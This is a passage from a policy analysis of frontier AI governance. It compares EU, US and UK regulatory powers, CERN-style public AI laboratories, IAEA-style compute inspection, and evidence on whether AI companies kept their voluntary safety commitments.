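Anthropic's detailed proposal is also looser than the comparison suggests. It gives legislators a list of powers to choose from. An agency might act if a developer had not published a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the company, block further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

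Two limits on the same menu would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to ask a court for any remedy. These limits would guard against arbitrary orders, a danger that became concrete when the government used export controls against Anthropic that same month. But a law with both limits could let a model reach the public before any official had objected. If government scientists spotted a danger that the company and its evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers later in the year might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

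### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has stronger powers over models already on the market. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

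The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through the model's programming interface or source code. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported when the powers took effect. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

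A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a withdrawal order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like those that went wrong in summer 2026. The exemption's scope may soon matter, because the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report on 4 December.

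### Three proposals before Congress

The US Congress has three major proposals for federal regulation, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
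|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, with no binding federal safety standards to apply | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | The Commerce Secretary, applying government safety standards |
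| When duties begin | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency halts almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording would be easier to apply to an AI system that was attacking a power grid than to a model that slowly made biological weapons easier to build.

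Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, so they might find dangers that a check at release would catch too late. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could also make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could turn Amodei's voluntary pacing into a legal duty. The Act's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of it applies. If developers built a new generation of models every four months, four generations could appear in that time.

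Passing any of these proposals will be difficult. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for regulation. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

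### One model's path through approval

A hypothetical developer finishes a model on 1 March and needs a licence to release it. The example is invented except for the review periods, which come from the American AI Security Act, a separate House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model and allow one 30-day extension.

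1. **1 March:** The developer gives the reviewers its test results, its release plan and two versions of the model, one without safeguards.
2. **During March:** The reviewers ask the model to break into 40 simulated company networks. It succeeds in 12 without safeguards and nine with them, while the safety standard allows four.
3. **31 March:** The agency explains the failure and extends the review. The developer starts closing accounts that make suspicious series of requests, and reserves the model's full hacking abilities for approved security firms.
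4. **30 April:** The public version now succeeds in only three networks. The agency approves it on condition that the developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours.
5. **1 August:** The developer wants to let the model work ten times longer on each problem. The weights have not changed, but the model now breaks into ten networks, so the developer must improve its safeguards and apply again.

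SB 53 would have let the company release the model on 1 March with a published summary of its risk assessment. The weakest version of Anthropic's proposal might also have allowed an immediate release, leaving the agency to go to court afterwards. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release the model on 30 April even if the NSA had not finished its review. This deadline protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it.

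### Liability and insurance

Liability discourages harm by threatening to make developers pay for it. Under a negligence rule, a victim must prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about how much care is enough. Strict liability removes this problem by making the developer pay for harm its model causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

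The state disclosure laws do much less for victims. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53's disclosure duties, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no new right to sue, though victims can still use other laws. Anthropic proposes that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity from lawsuits.

A developer may ignore the risk of damages larger than its assets. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring it to buy insurance, which would give it a reason to be careful before any accident happened. Suppose an accident costing $20 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average loss is $200 million a year, and an insurer might charge $250 million to cover it. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.4%, the average loss would fall to $80 million and the insurer might charge $100 million. The developer would save $150 million a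 year on its premium, so it would gain from buying the safeguards if they cost $60 million.

Insurers would need to know how likely serious AI accidents are, and there have been too few to estimate this well. Insurers would also cap what they pay, so a disaster that caused trillions of dollars in damage would leave most victims uncompensated. Liability and insurance therefore suit hacking or fraud, where losses are measurable and people can recover from them, but they are a poor substitute for regulatory approval when one failure could kill thousands.

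### Rules written before the risks are clear

Amodei makes one of the best arguments against early regulation. He says that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that matter little and omit some of the biggest risks. He bases this on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which is much easier to revise than a law, so he preferred transparency until the dangers became clearer.

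Legislators can put the basic duty in law and let an agency revise the tests. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and Anthropic proposes that an agency review the thresholds for covered companies every year. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance group Fathom, also rejects fixed rules. In comments published by Capitol Releases, he favours competing private verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. Like Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, that approach would work better for common harms than for rare disasters.

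Thresholds based on computing power will also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing power, so a future model below California's threshold could be as dangerous as today's leading models. A threshold based on abilities would track the danger more closely, but developers would have to test a model to know whether the law applied.

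### Delay and the burden on small firms

A 60-day review would make customers wait, including security teams that need the model to find flaws in their software. A common rule would at least delay all regulated developers equally. An agency that reviewed 20 models a year for 60 days each would have three or four reviews under way at any time, and each would need scarce specialists. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

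Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. SB 53 therefore exempts smaller frontier developers from publishing a safety framework, though they must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Anthropic's spending test would cover some of the companies that a revenue test misses, but both could miss a small team that cheaply reproduced a dangerous ability.

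### Development abroad

Trump responded to calls for regulation by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might also send developers or their customers abroad, but a company cannot escape most of these laws just by moving its headquarters. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and the EU's rules apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 passed, but that law's duties are light, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to licensing.

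In August 2026, five Democratic senators warned that sudden, unexplained limits on American models could lead customers to adopt Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted a process set out in law. Published tests and deadlines would let customers plan around a review, so binding regulation might harm American companies less than the improvised controls they already face.

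Foreign open-weight models would be harder to regulate. A 60-day review that covered only American models would use up nearly two-thirds of their 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American regulator could stop US companies from hosting or selling an unapproved Chinese model, but it would have much less power over a developer that published the weights abroad and did no business in the United States. People could still download the model.

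## The case for public and centralised AI research bodies

Blocking one model's release does not make the next model easier to understand. The arrangements described so far also leave frontier development with private companies, whose managers decide what most of the field's scientists work on. Supporters of public research bodies want governments to do some of the science themselves, and the most ambitious want them to take over frontier development.

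People often call such a plan a "CERN for AI", a phrase with no settled meaning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind it. Some writers mean a supplier of computing power for any large AI project, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while others mean a centre that works only on making AI safe. Four proposals cover most of the debate:

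| Proposal | Purpose | Cost | Who controls it | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing body | Find out what private models can do and how to make them safer | Hundreds of millions of pounds in Britain | A government, though companies control access to the models | The public in part; companies and security agencies see more |
| Public laboratory alongside companies | Build trustworthy models that companies might not | €30–35 billion over three years in the most detailed plan | Member countries | Everyone where openness is safe; members and partners otherwise |
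| Single international project | Replace private frontier development | Probably tens of billions a year, to match the leading companies | Member states | Members, on terms they negotiate |
| Public computing for universities | Let academics do research they could not otherwise afford | From tens of millions to a few billion | Public funders allocate it; researchers choose the questions | Usually everyone, through publication |

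Governments can adopt more than one of these, and Britain already has the first and the fourth. Only the third would end the race between companies, because it alone requires them to stop.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. None on its own could match American or Soviet physics, and many of their best scientists were leaving for the United States. Chatham House points out that by pooling money and expertise, they built accelerators on a scale no member could have reached alone.

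Member states fund CERN roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Its budget has recently been a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year. Each country sends two delegates to the governing council, one scientific and one political, but has a single vote. Because CERN's treaty obliges members to keep paying, physicists can plan machines that take decades to design and build. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

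Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for a CERN for AI. Writing in Science|Business, they trace CERN's success to six attributes: a treaty between governments, independence from industry and from any single government, shared scientific and political control, stable long-term funding, a single site, and the movement of scientists between CERN and their home institutions. They want a CERN for AI to be independent of the European Commission as well, and to take only public money.

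### The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliable, and that Europe cannot leave the problem to profit-seeking foreign companies or to regulation. They propose a European laboratory that would pursue several lines of research into trustworthy AI at once and build its own frontier models.

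*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory that borrows from ARPA's research structure rather than copying CERN's outright. ARPA, the American defence research agency, gives programme directors wide freedom to choose problems and fund outside teams. A director at the AI laboratory might pay three universities to try different ways of tracing why a model gave a particular answer. If one method worked on small models, the laboratory's own staff could try it on a large one under tighter security.

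A board of member countries would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the research still served the laboratory's mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. The first members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

Much of the €30–35 billion would go on computing. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimate that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Google had ordered 400,000 of them by 2024, besides millions of its own chips. The laboratory's three-year budget is about half of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Reddel and Pataki warned that catching up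 would cost more with every year of delay. Nobody has built the laboratory yet, so their estimate is probably too low by now.

A public laboratory could make restraint cheaper for private developers even if it never caught up with them. The fraud filter described earlier saved its developer only $2 million a year, much less than it cost. If a public laboratory designed a good filter and gave it away, a developer that saved the same amount and spent $1 million a year running the filter would gain $1 million a year. No company would pay for the design itself, because most of the benefit would go to its rivals and the public.

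Reddel and Pataki want the laboratory to serve society instead of shareholders, and think this would keep it out of the companies' dangerous competition. But they also propose that it sell its models and pay dividends to its members, and they hope for a market share worth trillions of euros. Directors who had promised their governments a return on that scale would have their own reasons to hurry. A public laboratory that competes for customers adds to the competition unless its members are willing to fund it when it falls behind.

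### What the EU has started

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The main result is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which began as a pilot in November 2025. It is a "virtual institute" with €107 million in research grants, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). The Centre's laboratory would cost about 300 times as much. RAISE connects existing researchers and will not have its own building. It mainly aims to help biologists, climate scientists and others use AI, and controlling frontier models is at most a small part of its work.

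The Commission also wants up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies and public bodies could train and run models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors. Much of the public money depends on a second phase. In the first phase, the EU can give up to four projects €100 million each and up to three others €200 million each, for a total of up to €1 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes the same sum as committed. Bidding closed in November 2026, and the winners have up to 18 months after signing contracts to start operating, so most centres are unlikely to open before 2028.

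| What made CERN work, according to CAIRNE | The Centre's design | EU programmes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | A Joint Undertaking, a partnership under existing EU law | Grants and tenders under existing EU programmes |
| Independence from industry, and public money only | Member countries in control, with screened private co-funding | Companies pledge models and computing to RAISE; private investors pay most of the cost of gigafactories |
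| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | A board of member countries, with separate expert boards | An academic advisory board for RAISE |
| Large, stable funding | €30–35 billion for the first three years | €107 million for RAISE; up to €10 billion for gigafactories |
| One site | One hub for staff and up to five for computing | No site for RAISE; up to seven gigafactories |
| Scientists who return home with what they learned | Joint programmes with universities and companies | Networks of researchers and doctoral students |

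Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. A Commission spokeswoman came close to agreeing in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, where she called the reference to CERN symbolic. In Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), several people at the launch of RAISE said the plan was too small and too slow. Under the EU's grant cycle, some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning specialist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, noted that scientists on projects then running had fixed their plans before ChatGPT appeared and could not easily change them.

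The Centre's own plan would not satisfy CAIRNE either. A Joint Undertaking is quicker to create than a treaty organisation, but it is an EU body, and private co-funding would give companies some influence. A treaty would make the laboratory more independent of both the EU and companies, but would take years to negotiate. At the present speed of AI development, the laboratory could by then have no realistic chance of building competitive models, though its research into reliability would still be useful.

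### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain took a cheaper route in November 2023, when it founded a public body, now called the AI Security Institute, to test models built by others. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require secret knowledge. A company may not be allowed to see the information it needs to determine whether its model could help build a weapon.

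The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a British institute with about 100 staff and £360 million in government backing. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

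Funding has helped Britain's AI Security Institute hire competent staff, but it has also depended on people accepting much less than industry would pay them. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to return to industry. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Few public bodies can expect everyone they need to make such financial sacrifices.

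The institute has no regulatory powers. Its researchers have access to models only because companies agree to it, and they don't learn how the models were trained. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. By September it was reporting that no organisation outside the United States had access to the successor, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* links this to reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence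 of any outcome".

A British law could require access from any company that sells models in Britain, but American companies could still keep unreleased models in the United States, and the American government could tell them to. Voluntary access also gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test. It is hard to know how much this affects their work, because the institute keeps much of its research private.

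A committee of British MPs has proposed dividing the work, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply the scientific evidence, and a separate regulator could pause training or prohibit a release. Scientists who had missed a danger would then not be judging their own advice. The institute would still need protection from ministers. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, so a government could close or redirect it without passing a law, much as the United States did with its own AI Safety Institute.

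### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a different kind of public body that will use frontier models to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, so ministers should find it harder to redirect than a unit inside a department.

The lab's independence from companies is weaker. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. *Great Britain*, a text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes OpenAI's half as computing and model credits, and Anthropic's as credits, access to its models and technical support. Credits have value only while the lab uses the donor's products. They may also cost the donor much less than their face value, since a company that has already built a model and has spare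 chips can serve another customer cheaply.

Up to two-thirds of the lab's initial resources therefore come from companies whose models may be part of the danger. This matters less than it would at the AI Security Institute, because the lab will develop vaccines and detection tools rather than judge whether a model is safe to release. Its scientists might still hesitate to publicise a fault in a donor's model. Government and industry also have personal ties. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes warm praise for the plan from Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser and now Anthropic's head of international affairs.

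### Computing for universities and public models

Academics face the same dependence on a smaller scale. In October 2026 Google offered up to 200 European researchers access to its scientific models and $3 million in computing credits through RAISE. Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026) puts this at about $15,000 each. That can pay for many experiments on a finished model, but it is far less than the cost of training a large one.

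Public computing gives researchers time on machines that no AI company controls. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, a year after a federal task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The EU has a network of 19 smaller "AI Factories". Britain combines computing with grants. UKRI, its public research funder, is giving a total of up to £60 million to two laboratories led by University College London and Oxford. One will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train models without huge central data centres.

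Some public institutions have trained general-purpose models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and methods. Outsiders can therefore study how its training shaped its behaviour, which customers of Claude or GPT cannot do with those models. But Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, so they could learn little from it about dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

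Spending on universities helps most with competence. It trains people who could later work for a regulator, without their first having to join a company they may one day have to inspect, but it doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an even smaller effort, an institute of about 14 scholars with $12 million a year. It would be patterned on the early RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability that later shaped nuclear policy.

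### One project in place of many

None of these bodies would slow the companies down. *Racing to the Precipice* and the later models of AI races suggest the more drastic remedy of eliminating competitors. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single institution, supported by its member states, be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. The members would ban such work everywhere else, but companies could still make specialised systems. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

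Demis Hassabis has supported a milder version. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he described an international equivalent of CERN in which the world's best scientists would take the final steps towards human-level AI together, with help from philosophers and economists. The detailed plan he set out in July was instead for an American standards body, and in October he told a summit in Dublin that an international one would eventually be needed. Either standards body would leave Google free to build its own models.

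Pooling AI research offers scientific advantages as well as a slower pace. At present, a safety researcher at one company may not know that a rival's researchers have already tried the same idea and failed. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, compares today's developers to people who must each put up a building alone, without all the necessary skills, because law or mistrust prevents them from working together. In this comparison, a joint team would make a safer building, but Brundage says he is not sure that a joint project is the right overall plan for AI.

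In Gan's model, a rule that maximised three companies' combined payoff cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, which suggests how much the slower pace might help. A single project has only one payoff to maximise, so its managers would have no reason to go faster than that rule allows. If they answered to governments, they might also count harm to outsiders, which the rule ignores. These figures assume that everyone capable of racing has joined.

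Getting everyone to join would be extremely expensive. At $900 billion, Anthropic alone would cost more than 20 times the Centre's three-year budget. Governments could ban private frontier work without buying the companies, but investors would probably challenge the ban in court, and a government whose pension funds held shares in those companies would also have reason to hesitate.

A partnership without the leading countries might be easier to form. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle-sized economies could pool computing, data and staff to build competitive models, and cites CERN and the aircraft-maker Airbus as precedents. By its estimate, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, which leaves around a tenth for all other countries. That may be enough to train a frontier model,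 because no developer uses all of a country's chips, but such a partnership would not end the AI race because it would be another competitor.

### Would one project be safer than several?

In the best-known comparison, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) of the research organisation Forethought consider whether the United States and its allies should merge their frontier developers into one project. They are very uncertain but lean against a merger, mainly because of what the people in charge of the merged project could do.

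With several developers, no single group controls the most capable models. A customer refused by one company can go to another, and a company that used its models to seek political power would face rivals with similar ones. A single project would remove these checks. Its directors, or the government that controlled them, could decide who may use the world's most powerful AI and on what terms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the best counterargument, that an international project would raise fewer doubts about legitimacy if democratically accountable members from every region took part. A national project would fail that demanding condition by putting the same power in one government's hands, and even an international one could come under the control of whichever member hosted its data centres.

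A merger might also make the race between states worse. Chinese leaders could see a single Western project as an attempt to gain a decisive military advantage and respond with a larger programme of their own. The figures from *Racing to the Precipice* show how this could cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors. When all teams know one another's capabilities, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster. Merging them into two national teams would lower the chance to 42% if enmity stayed at 0.5. If enmity rose to 1, because each side now regarded the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the chance would return to 67%.

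The arguments for and against centralisation are more evenly balanced on mistakes and theft. If three laboratories each have an 80% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a common training method, and they work independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one notices is 99.2%. A single project with one scientific culture might do little better than 80%, and every model it made would contain the flaw. However, having more laboratories increases the risk of theft. If each has a 10% chance of losing its model weights to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A single project has fewer sites to protect and can afford better security, but foreign intelligence services would try much harder to get in.

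A single worldwide project would be easier to staff than a public laboratory that has to outbid private employers, because if private frontier work were illegal, scientists who wanted to do it would have to join. But at present a researcher who thinks a company is being reckless can leave for a competitor, and managers know this. If there were only one project, a scientist who disagreed with how it was run could quit only by leaving the field.

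Particle physics also differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison with CERN. The Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's physicists discovered in 2012, has no commercial or military use. CERN's members could therefore share everything, and lost little when another country benefited. A frontier AI project would produce something with enormous commercial and military value, so members would argue over access, and its scientists could not safely publish all of their work. Without CERN's openness and ban on military research, the project might resemble a weapons laboratory more than it resembles CERN.

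CERN's equipment also stays useful longer. Its main collider has run since 2008 and still produces new results, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. Countries needed CERN because none of them could afford a collider alone, but several private companies can already afford to train frontier models. A shared AI laboratory would be justified only if it did work those companies neglect.

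In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier proposes an international body that would research AI risks but not build models. It would take lessons from CERN and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess existing research for governments. Such a body would avoid most of the objections to a single project, since nobody could seize power with safety research alone, but it would not stop anyone from racing to build advanced AI.

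### An inspection agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers another model, in which countries keep their own laboratories and let international inspectors check them. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need a similar body for the most advanced AI. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models.

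Diplomats faced a similar choice after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, a plan similar to a single AI project. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest role. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check whether any is missing. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb.

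Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure, and that only a few companies can make the chips. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time would need about 2.9 million days to reach the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. A developer with 100,000 such chips could do it in about 29 days, but they would use as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors could find such a site, count its chips and compare its usage records with the developer's declarations.

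The comparison with plutonium fails once a model has been trained. Each new bomb requires someone to produce or steal more plutonium, but a thief can copy a model's weights at almost no cost and run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold, 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same 29 days, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch. An agency could lower its threshold, but it would then have to examine a lot of harmless work.

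The IAEA's political limits are just as relevant. When a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot shut down a reactor itself. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced a few weeks later that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also exempts its five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from the inspections that other members must accept. An AI agency would need to inspect those two countries first, because they have most of the chips and nearly all the leading developers.

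Inspection would still require less of countries than a single project would. Each could keep its own companies and secrets, while the agency checked only that none had exceeded an agreed limit. Fudenberg and Koh's work on repeated competition suggests this could help, because rivals can sustain a safe pace more easily when each would quickly learn that the other had sped up. Inspectors would need reliable tests for dangerous abilities before they could enforce a limit on anything except computing power, and national institutes could develop those tests without waiting for a treaty. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

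## Have AI companies kept their commitments when it cost them?

Governments would have less need for inspectors or public laboratories if AI companies reliably kept their promises. Companies can easily keep a promise while it suits their business, so the most useful evidence comes from times when keeping one would have meant losing money, time or their position against rivals.

### The White House commitments of 2023

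In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

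Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that all 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, giving 1 if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised and 0 if they did not. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

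The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google met one, and the other 11 companies met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits its company scores.)

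A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. A company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to explain how, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all. The 17% therefore measures disclosure, and actual security could be much higher. A point can also be misleading. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

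The scores suggest that companies disclose most readily what helps them commercially. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also promotes their products. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. High scores don't prove that the commitments changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better because the commitments were closer to how they already worked.

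The White House never set up a way to check whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability, which requires that others can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The commitments let others observe some of what the companies did, but gave no body the power to demand justification or impose consequences.

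### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose severe risks it could not keep below thresholds it had set itself.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. On that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none a year after the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it did not finish until August 2025. The promise also requires stopping, which would cost a company more than publishing a framework, and the number of frameworks cannot show whether a company would do it.

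The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is.

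### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. One of the three was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who reportedly played a key role in the dismissal but later supported Altman's return, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

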